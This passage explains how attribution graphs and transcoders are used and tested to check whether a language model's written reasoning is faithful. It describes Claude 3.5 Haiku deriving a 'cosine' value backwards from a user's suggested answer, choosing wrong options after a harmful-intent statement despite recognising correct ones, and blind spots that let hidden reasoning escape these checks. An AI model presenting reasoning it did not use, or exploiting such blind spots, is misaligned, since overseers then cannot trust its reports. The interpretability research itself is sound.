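A CLT feature writes to several layers, so adding a change at each of them while the model runs can count the same effect twice. If the feature writes to layers 2 and 3, the original model may have produced part of the layer-3 output in response to layer 2. Changing layer 2 would then already alter layer 3, and the investigator's separate change to layer 3 would alter it again.

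Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method called constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. For each one, add the change given by the formula above to the recorded MLP output.
3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in that range held at the new values, and let all later MLP layers compute as usual.

The last layer in the range is the intervention layer. After it, the original model's MLP layers respond to the intervention on their own. Setting the intervention layer too early leaves out much of what the feature writes, while setting it too late leaves little of the model to respond.

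In the acronym prompt, for example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through "say" features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of inhibiting the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the intervention range extended further, because holding those layers fixed stops the "say" features from passing the change on.

An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range so they can respond to the change. It includes more of the feature's effects but passes them repeatedly through the transcoder, whose errors build up. It also relies on the replacement model to predict those effects, which makes it a poor test of that model.

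### Agreement that is guaranteed

Some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. Constrained patching uses the same decoder vectors, encoder vectors and frozen attention that determine a direct edge's weight, so the response of a target within the patched range has to match its direct edge in the graph.

Suppose a graph contains a path from feature A to B, from B to C, and from C to the output token. Inhibiting A will almost certainly reduce B's activity, so that reduction provides little evidence for the path. Changes in C and the output token are stronger evidence because they might not occur. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the effect, or the original model may not use the path through B and C. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. In the cosine problem with a suggested answer, a lower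 probability of writing "8" is stronger evidence than a fall in the activity of the "divide by 5" features.

Constrained patching also keeps attention patterns at their recorded values, so the experiment misses any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends. In the "BOMB" example, the injection led to a refusal only when the researchers let the attention patterns change. A user's suggestion could also act by changing attention. If inhibiting the suggestion has little effect with attention frozen, the investigator should repeat the test with attention unfrozen before concluding that the suggestion did not influence the model.

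### How well graphs predict the effects

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and recorded how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph, counting all paths, predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output. Both did better than the feature's activation alone.

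They then compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much removing the first feature changed the second's activity in the model. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relation, averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

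A correlation of 0.72 makes the graph a good guide to which features to test, but it doesn't show that any particular edge is real. The researchers used absolute values, so the correlation also doesn't measure whether the graph predicts the direction of an effect. Some of the agreement is probably automatic, because they patched each feature's own layer and the next two, where direct effects have to match.

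A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare the effects in later layers. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The differences compounded over later layers, where the direction of the change became gradually less accurate and its size could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect that the size goes wrong because the local replacement model lacks the original's normalization, which keeps vectors at a standard scale.

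A larger transcoder doesn't solve this. The largest CLTs for the 18-layer model were slightly less faithful in direction than smaller ones, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. PLTs had about the same cosine similarities as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

These figures seem hard to reconcile with successes like the Sacramento swap. The discrepancy may arise partly because the case studies used coarse tests. The researchers usually changed a whole supernode at once and checked whether other supernodes and the output moved in the expected direction. They also tried intervening at different layers and used the one with the largest effect. A graph can pass such tests even if it is wrong about individual features and the size of their effects.

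Choosing the layer with the largest effect also biases the result upwards. If an investigator tests irrelevant features at 15 layers, one layer will still have the largest effect, and that effect may look impressive by itself. To account for this, the investigator can choose the layer on one set of prompts and report the effect on another, or repeat the search over layers with a control group of features.

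### How a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism

Anthropic's researchers had recognised that a transcoder might use different mechanisms from the model it imitates. In an informal note, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a simple example. The model to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A transcoder trained on varied lists learned almost exactly these two parts for each number. When Olah made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list as a whole and produced the right output for it.

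The model itself processes that list the same way as any other. The transcoder had memorised the list because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three. In a language model, the same effect could make a calculation look like a memorised answer, especially for problems that are common in the transcoder's training text.

Olah proposed training the transcoder to match both the model's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. This removed the memorised feature in his example. He describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where features overlap.

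He also points out that a transcoder can diverge from the model only to a limited extent, because it has to reproduce the model's true state after each layer in only one non-linear step. That argument is weaker for a CLT, because a feature in an early layer can write to a later one and skip the layers between.

### The argument that CLTs favour unfaithful circuits

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, argues that CLT training rewards such skipping. The researchers built a toy model by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 for true or −1 for false. It determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the pairs:

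e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The sum of e, f, g and h is 2 when both pairs differ, so i is 1. Otherwise the sum is at most 1 and i is 0. The model therefore needs two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

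The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly as well as the intermediate values. A graph based on this CLT would show one step from the inputs to the answer, whereas a PLT trained on the same model kept both steps.

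The sparsity penalty favors letting an active early feature write the result of a later step, because that adds much less to the penalty than activating another feature to perform the step. The penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of ten layers, that length is √10, or about 3.2. For ten features that each write one such vector, the lengths add up to 10. The tanh in the penalty widens the gap, because a strongly active feature incurs about the same penalty however many layers it writes to.

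This incentive is limited, because a lookup table can cover 16 inputs with very few features but can't cover every possible sentence. A CLT for a language model therefore has to keep some intermediate steps, but we can't tell from the toy model how many it loses.

### Evidence from real models

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence from language models is preliminary. They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a per-layer transcoder (PLT) on GPT-2 small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLT's were spread fairly evenly. On several dozen prompts for Gemma 2 2B, CLT features in the first two layers accounted for nearly all of the contribution to the most likely next token. In the PLT graphs, the contribution built up steadily through the layers.

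This is what we would expect if CLTs skip steps, but it doesn't prove that they do. CLTs are designed to merge features that repeat from layer to layer, and this merging also moves activity towards the early layers without removing any real step.

The MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised, is a more telling example. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word is "sell". The PLT graph contains features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combine with other features that promote "sell" and related words. The verb features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Inhibiting them moderately made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on the verb form in an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised.

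The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, which mainly connected early features directly to "sell". A reader of that graph would conclude that the model recites the text from memory, while a reader of the PLT graph would conclude that it also uses general knowledge of grammar. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the PLT could be wrong. But the inhibition results show that the grammatical features affect the output, and the CLT graph does not show them.

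One reply from CLT users is that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. That standard is reasonable for predicting a model's behaviour, but less helpful for checking whether the model took the steps it wrote in its chain of thought. One proposed remedy is to penalise a feature's decoder vectors separately for each layer, but a CLT user who tried something similar on Qwen3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Limiting each feature to a few nearby layers might work better, but the researchers who proposed it hadn't tested it.

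*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, also warns that looking for the smallest circuit that still performs a task can produce misleading explanations. The post concerns a different method, in which researchers train models with most of their weights set to zero.

### Claims that a step did or didn't happen

If CLTs tend to skip steps, a missing step in a CLT graph is weak evidence that the model didn't take it. This further weakens the case that the model was guessing in the version of the cosine problem that had no suggested answer.

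The bias described in the 2026 paper can't easily explain the features in the suggested-answer case. There the CLT graph shows several steps, from 4 through division by 5 to 0.8, although the sparsity penalty would favour a single step. The features could still be wrong in some other way, so they need testing too.

Ordinary interventions don't always reveal a skipped step. Suppose an investigator suppresses one of the lookup features in the toy model's CLT. If the intervention covers only the first layer, the values e to h change, and the original second layer then changes i. If it covers both layers, it changes i directly. Either way the answer changes, as the one-step graph predicts, so the result confirms that the feature matters but doesn't show whether the model uses an intermediate step.

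To find that out, the investigator has to interfere with the step itself. In the toy model, this means keeping the inputs the same but blocking e, f, g and h from reaching the second layer. The answer then changes, which the one-step graph can't explain. In a language model, the investigator can use a PLT to look for the intermediate value, inhibit it after the early layers have run, and see whether the final answer changes.

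### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for chance, and the neuroscientists wanted to show that this can produce false results.

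*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of AI models has similar problems. In one demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. The network had learned nothing, yet some of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the network's internal vectors with some success. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found features that looked interpretable in untrained transformers, and circuit searches produced explanations of random networks.

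Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, so this is a reason not to put much trust in plausible labels and tidy diagrams. It casts less doubt on the Sacramento result, because an untrained network can't name the capital of Texas, and swapping two groups of features couldn't make it name the capital of California.

The paper's more serious objection applies even to trained models and causal experiments. A model often has several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit the same results. In the cosine problem, a model might have both an honest estimate and a path from the user's suggestion, either of which could produce 0.8 on its own. Inhibiting one would change nothing, because the other would still produce 0.8. An investigator who inhibited only the path from the user's suggestion would wrongly conclude that the suggestion played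 no part. The paper recommends using richer interventions to distinguish between the explanations, and reporting all those that still fit the results.

It also recommends computational controls, in which researchers run the same analysis on a system that lacks the proposed mechanism. For an attribution graph, the most thorough control would be to randomise the model's weights. But the existing transcoder has only learned to imitate the trained model, so the investigator would have to train another one. Comparing the chosen features with randomly selected ones takes less computation. If the chosen group were no different from a random one, the chance of it having a larger effect than each of 20 random groups would be 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

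The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements. An investigator can build graphs without the controls to look for ideas, and needs them only when presenting an idea as a finding.

### The tests a claim of unfaithful reasoning needs

Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning in Qwen models is a useful example to follow. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, they set two conditions for planning that the model could have failed to meet. It had to represent the planned word before writing it, and that representation had to affect what the model wrote.

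For the cosine problem, the claim is that the model derived 0.8 from the user's suggested 4 while presenting it as the cosine of 23,423. At a minimum, the investigator should run these tests:

1. Change the suggestion and nothing else. If the user suggests 3, a model working backwards should write 0.6.
2. Keep the suggestion and change the angle. A model working backwards should still write 0.8, whereas a model that calculates the cosine should usually write something else.
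3. Inhibit the features for the suggested 4, and measure the probability that the model writes 0.8.
4. Replace those features with the ones for 3, taken from a prompt in which the user suggested 3. The model should write 0.6, even though the prompt still contains the 4.
5. Inhibit at least 20 random groups with the same number of features and similar layers and activations. Use the same strengths and the same search over intervention layers as for the chosen group.
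6. Make the same change at other positions, including the 4 in 23,423. It should have much less effect there.
7. Repeat the tests on a problem the model can solve, such as the square root of 0.64, where the suggestion shouldn't determine the answer.

It makes sense to start with the first two tests because they need no access to the model's internals. If the written value doesn't follow the suggestion, there is little reason to build a graph. If it does, the swap in the fourth test is the most informative internal experiment, because its expected result is a particular wrong number.

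Lindsey and colleagues don't describe a swap or a comparison with random features for the cosine problem. In the poem study, they tested whether position mattered by making the same change at each token in turn. The change affected the rhyme only at the line break where the graph had located the plan.

A claim that the model skipped a calculation needs further support. The investigator should build graphs with both a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a per-layer transcoder (PLT), and show that the same transcoders reveal the calculation on a similar problem that the model can solve.

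All of these tests concern one problem, and the model may handle others differently. To claim that a model tends to reason backwards, an investigator should choose the feature groups, intervention strengths and layer on a few problems, then test those same choices on new problems and count both successes and failures.

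## What a graph can miss

Interventions test the mechanisms an investigator has found in a graph, but the graph may omit the one that matters. The method holds attention patterns fixed, can't trace anything back past an error node, and shows only features that were active. Each graph covers only one output token. Any of these limits can hide the influence that makes a chain of thought unfaithful, so a graph with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence of faithful reasoning than it looks.

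### Three figures that are not detection rates

Anthropic's two papers from March 2025 contain three figures that readers could mistake for the share of unfaithful reasoning that graphs detect.

| Figure | What it measures | Model |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | Prompts for which graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 50% | Prompts on which the replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original | 18-layer research model |
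| 21.7% | Reconstruction error of the largest cross-layer transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

To measure a detection rate, researchers would need a set of answers whose written reasoning they knew was unfaithful. They would build a graph for each answer and count how often someone reading the graph noticed the problem. None of these figures comes from such an experiment.

The 25% is a rough judgement by Lindsey and colleagues, who say the success rate is difficult to quantify. It covers only the prompts they happened to try, and they counted a prompt as a success if they learned something about the model from it. For example, the prompt about the capital of Texas was a success, although it involved no written reasoning to check. They say that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

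The 50% match is for the full replacement model, not the local one that attribution graphs use. It was also measured on selected prompts, so it doesn't describe ordinary text.

The 21.7% is an average over the model's layers, and it doesn't measure how much unfaithful reasoning a graph would miss. A transcoder could miss a fifth of the model's activity and still capture every step of a particular calculation, or miss only 2% and lack the one feature that represents the user's hint.

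### Frozen attention

Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph shows what information the model copied between positions but not why it attended to those positions. For many prompts, this leaves out the interesting part of the computation, and Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, then a second one that breaks off after "Aunt", and continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

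A graph can leave out how the model chose its answer, as one multiple-choice example shows. The researchers asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku correctly answered B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options and to a feature active on the text after "(B)". It shows that the model copied the letter, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. Looking further, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these played a crucial role.

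An attribution graph may not show why a model chose a particular option in a multiple-choice question. This is a serious problem for checking written reasoning, because the usual hint experiments use such questions. Suppose a black square next to option C leads the model to choose C. The graph might show only that the model copied the letter C from the list, and it might look much the same if the model had chosen C because it knew the answer.

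### Explaining where attention goes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention patterns. Before an attention head takes information from other positions, it computes a score for each of them. The position that receives the information is called the query, and a position it might come from is called a key. If x_q and x_k are the vectors at the two positions, the score is

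score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W x_k

where W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Each vector is a sum of features plus a bias and an error, so the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and u_i are the activation and vector of feature i at the query position, and b_j and v_j are the activation and vector of feature j at the key position. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs of features for just one head and one pair of positions, so the investigator looks only at the largest terms.

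The investigator also has to know which attention heads contributed to an edge. This is hard to calculate in an ordinary graph, because an edge can span many layers and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using features from sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But they lose a main advantage of transcoders, because their edges have to pass through the non-linear MLP neurons. The connections may therefore be hard to interpret or may hold only for that prompt.

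For the World War II question, the new graphs showed a fairly small group of heads that tend to attend to correct answers. This tendency was always present and became stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B in the input to these heads, and in other experiments added them to A or C. The results supported it.

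The method recovers the link between recognising the right year and writing B, but it only partly explains how the model recognised the year. The "correct answer" features seemed to depend on features for the end of World War II, both at "1945" and in the question, but error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

A position's score also doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, because that depends on the other positions' scores too. If there are two positions, one with a score of 5 gets 98% of the attention when the other scores 1, but 50% when the other also scores 5. To explain why a head gave little attention to the correct option, an investigator may therefore need to find out what raised the score of a different one. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to identify such effects.

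### Checking an answer without working it out

Using the new graphs, Kamath and colleagues also found a mechanism that matters for written explanations. They asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it correctly said yes. They expected the model to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour matched, and others did so when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads changed the answer to no.

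An ordinary graph would have been misleading here because it adds all the attention heads together, and the difference lay in which heads carried the information. For both colours, it would show strong inputs from fairly general features on the word "banana", with no clear reason why the answers differed.

The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the researchers asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, features for numbers 5 apart interacted with the "5" in the question. Again, the researchers found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the sum. If the model explained its answer by writing "18 + 5 is 23, so the statement is true", it could be describing an addition it never did. Nobody would notice this from the text, because the explanation and the answer would both be correct.

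### Wrong answers after a statement of harmful intent

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case where attention led a model to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as they would a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

The researchers wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they began each prompt with a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what it would get by guessing.

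To find out whether the model still recognised the right answers, the researchers measured the activity of its "correct answer" feature. In about 93% of cases, this feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The model answered about 52% of the questions incorrectly, so it must often have recognised the right option but chosen the other.

The explanation involved a feature that Anthropic calls "refuse and redirect", which is usually active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the attention heads that select an answer, this feature on the query side interacted with features for harmful phrases on the key side, which lowered the attention scores. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Suppressing only the "refuse and redirect" feature brought the model's accuracy back to 93%.

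An ordinary attribution graph would probably have shown the model copying the letter of the wrong option, much as the World War II graph showed it copying B. An investigator might have concluded that the model didn't know the answer. If the user had asked for a justification, the model might have given factual arguments for the wrong option without mentioning the statement of harmful intent that had changed its choice. The experiment didn't test the model's written reasoning, only its choices.

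Parts of the mechanism are still unclear. Suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the correct option didn't consistently restore the right answer, though boosting it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests many layers may contribute to detecting harm. Error terms also interacted with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways the researchers couldn't fully describe.

The results don't show that the model was deliberately withholding answers. A model that recognised the right option and always avoided it would score close to 0%. A score near 50% better fits Anthropic's description, in which the interference leaves both options with similar amounts of attention. But a model that deliberately chose the wrong option on about half of the questions would also score near 50%.

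### Graphs with attention features

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, replaces the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes the attention replacement, called Lorsa. Each Lorsa layer has many more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active at a time, and each carries information along a single direction. This should make them easier to interpret than the original heads, which may each do several unrelated things or share one operation among them.

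Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents the resulting graphs for Qwen3 1.7B. For each attention feature, the site lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. If the model attended to a user's suggested answer, the list might include features for trusting the user or for numbers in general.

These graphs show why an attention pattern occurs while still using transcoders, but Lorsa, like the transcoders, imitates the model and can make errors. Anthropic's researchers had tried multitoken transcoders, which also replace attention layers with features, but Kamath and colleagues found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. An investigator should therefore check how much of an OpenMOSS graph comes from errors before relying on it. Qwen3 1.7B is a small model, so attention in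 larger models may work differently.

Another option is to simplify the model's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that led GPT-2 to use far fewer connections between positions. The retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. This makes the graphs much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model. Anyone using them to check whether the original model's chain of thought was faithful still has to show that both models reason in the same way.

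*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for studying what individual attention heads do across many texts. But newer methods don't always include attention. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, still records the attention patterns and holds them fixed. An investigator should therefore check how a recent graph handles attention.

### Errors that lead nowhere

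Every path that reaches an error node ends there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, but scrambles the letters and capitals of the request. Haiku refuses. Its graph contains features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the investigator can't tell which part of the request the model recognised as harmful.

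The transcoder probably did badly because the text was so unlike its training text. The same could happen with a chain of thought full of odd abbreviations, private notation or mixed languages. Such a chain of thought is also hard for a person to follow, so the graph may fail when the reader most needs it.

These errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out over many graphs as random noise would. If a transcoder never learned a feature for some concept, that concept will end up in the error nodes every time, and a hundred graphs built with the same transcoder could all miss it.

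Better transcoders have only gradually reduced the influence that passes through error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a per-layer version that used the same number of active features. The cross-layer version improved the replacement score, the share of influence that avoids error nodes, by 0.04, but more than a third of the influence in their graphs still passed through error nodes. According to *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recent methods have made features easier to interpret but have not improved our understanding of the errors. The post adds that some errors may be irreducible, in which case training a larger transcoder won't eliminate them all.

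### Features that stayed silent

Sometimes a model gives an answer because the features that would have stopped it are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default when a user asks the assistant something. If the question is about a familiar person, other features suppress these default features and the model answers.

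Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 3 from the features for the assistant's role and −4 from a feature for a famous athlete. Its pre-activation is −1, so its activation is 0. Its outgoing edges are therefore all 0 too, and the graph leaves it out. But if the athlete's name had been unfamiliar, the feature's activation would have been 3, which might have led the model to say it didn't know.

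This matters most when a model makes something up. For example, Haiku invented an answer when asked to name a paper by a particular researcher. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that it recognised the researcher's name and wrongly treated the question as one it could answer. A graph of the invented title could show what made those words likely, but by default it wouldn't show why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Likewise, a graph of the made-up value can't show why the model didn't respond that it couldn't calculate the cosine.

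An investigator who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, but such features are hard to find among the millions that are inactive on any one prompt. One solution is to compare similar prompts. The researchers paired prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and an invented Michael Batkin, and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair, including those active for the invented name but not the familiar one. For written reasoning, an investigator could compare a problem where the model writes that it can't do a calculation with one where it makes up the result. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for features that would become active if just one other feature were removed, which wouldn't require a second prompt.

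Comparing prompts is also difficult, because transcoders often split a concept into several narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Similarly, a model might use a hint on two problems without any single "using the hint" feature being active on both. If an investigator finds such a feature on one problem, its absence on another doesn't show that the model ignored the hint there.

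### Influence spread over a long text

A graph for one token treats the text before it as given. If a model writes a misleading assumption in its second sentence and then reasons correctly from it, a graph for the final answer may lead back to that assumption and show nothing wrong. The investigator would need another graph to find out why the model wrote the assumption.

Small influences are harder to find, because there may be no single token where they matter. For example, a model might make 101 independent wording choices while it weighs two options, then pick the option that most of them favoured. Without a hint, each choice is equally likely to go either way. If a hint raises the logit for the wording that favours option A by 0.2 each time, the probability of that wording rises only from 50% to 55%, but the probability that the model picks A rises from 50% to about 84%. In any one graph,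 the hint's contribution might be too small to survive pruning.

A real model's word choices aren't independent, and its conclusion isn't a simple vote. But the example shows how a hint could largely determine an answer while having little effect on any single token an investigator might select.

Some newer methods trace more than a single output token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a chain of thought and combines the results into one compact graph for each sentence. This gives a better view of what the whole sentence depended on, but the graph could still miss anything that acts mainly through unselected tokens. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead traces the causes of a concept inside the model. That could help when a concept, such as the user's preferred answer, affects many words without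 appearing in any of them. However, the investigator has to choose which concept to trace, so an unexpected influence would still be easy to miss.

### What a clean graph is worth

Because of these blind spots, an investigator needs to know how much a clean result should change their mind, which depends on how often the method finds a problem when there is one.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 chains of thought hide the real reasoning. If the method catches a quarter of these and never raises a false alarm, it finds 50 and misses 150. Those 150 and the 800 honest cases make up the 950 clean results. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of hidden reasoning from 20% to 150/950, or about 16%.

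If the method catches 90% of the hidden cases, it misses only 20, and the probability falls to 20/820, or about 2%. In general, with a prior probability p and a catch rate c,

P(hidden | clean) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

| Share of hidden cases caught | Probability of hidden reasoning after a clean graph |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

False alarms make a clean result less informative. If the method catches a quarter of the hidden cases but also flags 10% of the honest ones, the probability that a case is hidden is about 17% after a clean result. If it flagged hidden and honest cases equally often, a clean result would leave that probability at its starting value of 20%.

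The 25% in this example is a different figure from the 25% of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight. Investigators should record unreadable graphs separately from clean ones. Suppose that only a quarter of graphs are readable, regardless of whether the reasoning is honest, and that the method catches 90% of the hidden cases among those. A readable, clean graph then lowers the probability of hidden reasoning from 20% to about 2%, while an unreadable one leaves it at 20%. Counting both as "no problem found" would give about 16% for the whole group, which is too high for the clean graphs and too low for the unreadable ones.

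Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They write that if their present methods found no problem, this would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance that the methods missed a problem. They are writing about a whole model, but the same reasoning applies to a single chain of thought. In the example, the fall from 20% to 16% is a modest update, and an investigator would need evidence of a much higher catch rate to claim a larger one.

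Building more graphs doesn't necessarily reveal what the first one missed, because graphs built with the same transcoder and frozen attention have the same limitations. If each of five graphs of the same chain of thought had an independent 25% chance of revealing hidden reasoning when it was present, five clean results would lower the probability of hidden reasoning from 20% to about 6%. But if the model's reasoning depends on an attention pattern that none of the graphs explains, the other four clean graphs add no evidence to the first.

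## What independent replications found

Graphs built with the same transcoder tend to miss the same things, so a finding is more convincing when it also appears in other models or with other methods. Some researchers have applied the same method to open models, which helps show whether the original findings are specific to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Others have studied the same behaviour without a transcoder to see whether the findings depend on it. The AI start-up Goodfire built a graph for a mechanism that researchers had already worked out by other methods and compared the results.

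Replications have generally reproduced the simple findings, especially the two-step route from Dallas to Austin. None of these studies repeats the suggested-answer case, in which Haiku worked backwards from 4 to 0.8. Some are only partly independent of the original work, because Emmanuel Ameisen, the first author of Anthropic's paper on the method, took part in two.

### The same method on open models

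The largest replication effort is a joint report that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published in August 2025, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. By then, at least three programs could build attribution graphs: circuit-tracer, EleutherAI's library Attribute, and Goodfire's code. A finding is therefore less likely to come from a mistake in one program. The models were small (GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B). Circuit-tracer first used per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and later added cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which the other two programs also support.

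The contributors say they reproduced many of the original findings, including the two-step Dallas route in Gemma 2 2B. Several models have features for the letters in a word, which help with acronyms and rhymes. To find a rhyme for "bent", the models used a dedicated "-ent" feature along with features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The contributors couldn't tell whether the models really combine these inexact matches or whether the transcoder had split one feature into several.

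The method also produced new results. Llama 3.2 1B has features that mark the end of a clause, and it uses them on ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next verb. Changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

The contributors found these behaviours less exciting than Haiku's and attributed this to the size of the models. They mentioned rationalised answers only in their list of open questions, where they asked whether researchers can distinguish a model that rationalises a preconceived answer from one that simply makes a mistake.

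On 260 prompts for GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with about the same number of parameters, although the difference wasn't dramatic. The ranking was the same on Llama 3.2 1B, and it agrees with Anthropic's comparison on its private 18-layer model.

The researchers tried to improve a set of GPT-2 transcoders by training them further to make the replacement model's output probabilities match the original model's more closely. The gap, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The closer match therefore did not make the model's answers easier to trace.

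### Where other methods give a different picture

The clearest mismatch concerns addition. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral on which a number's position reflects both its size and its place in repeating cycles, such as the cycle of last digits. The models then add numbers using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show only lookup-table features for particular combinations of numbers, not a helix. Lindsey and colleagues explain that transcoders can "shatter" such a structure because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry.

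The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" in Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 could be part of a smoother method that covers all digits, such as trigonometric addition. That method has no step for carrying a 1 either, so the model's own explanation of the sum would be no more accurate. But investigators should be cautious about claiming that a model looks up its answers in a table.

### What the collaborators thought the method was worth

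Different people wrote the sections of the joint report, and their emphasis varies, though they don't openly disagree about the value of attribution graphs. Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath write that existing tools are imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions, and they want the field to devote more of its effort to using them. They credit behavioural experiments, rather than graphs, with discovering unfaithful chains of thought.

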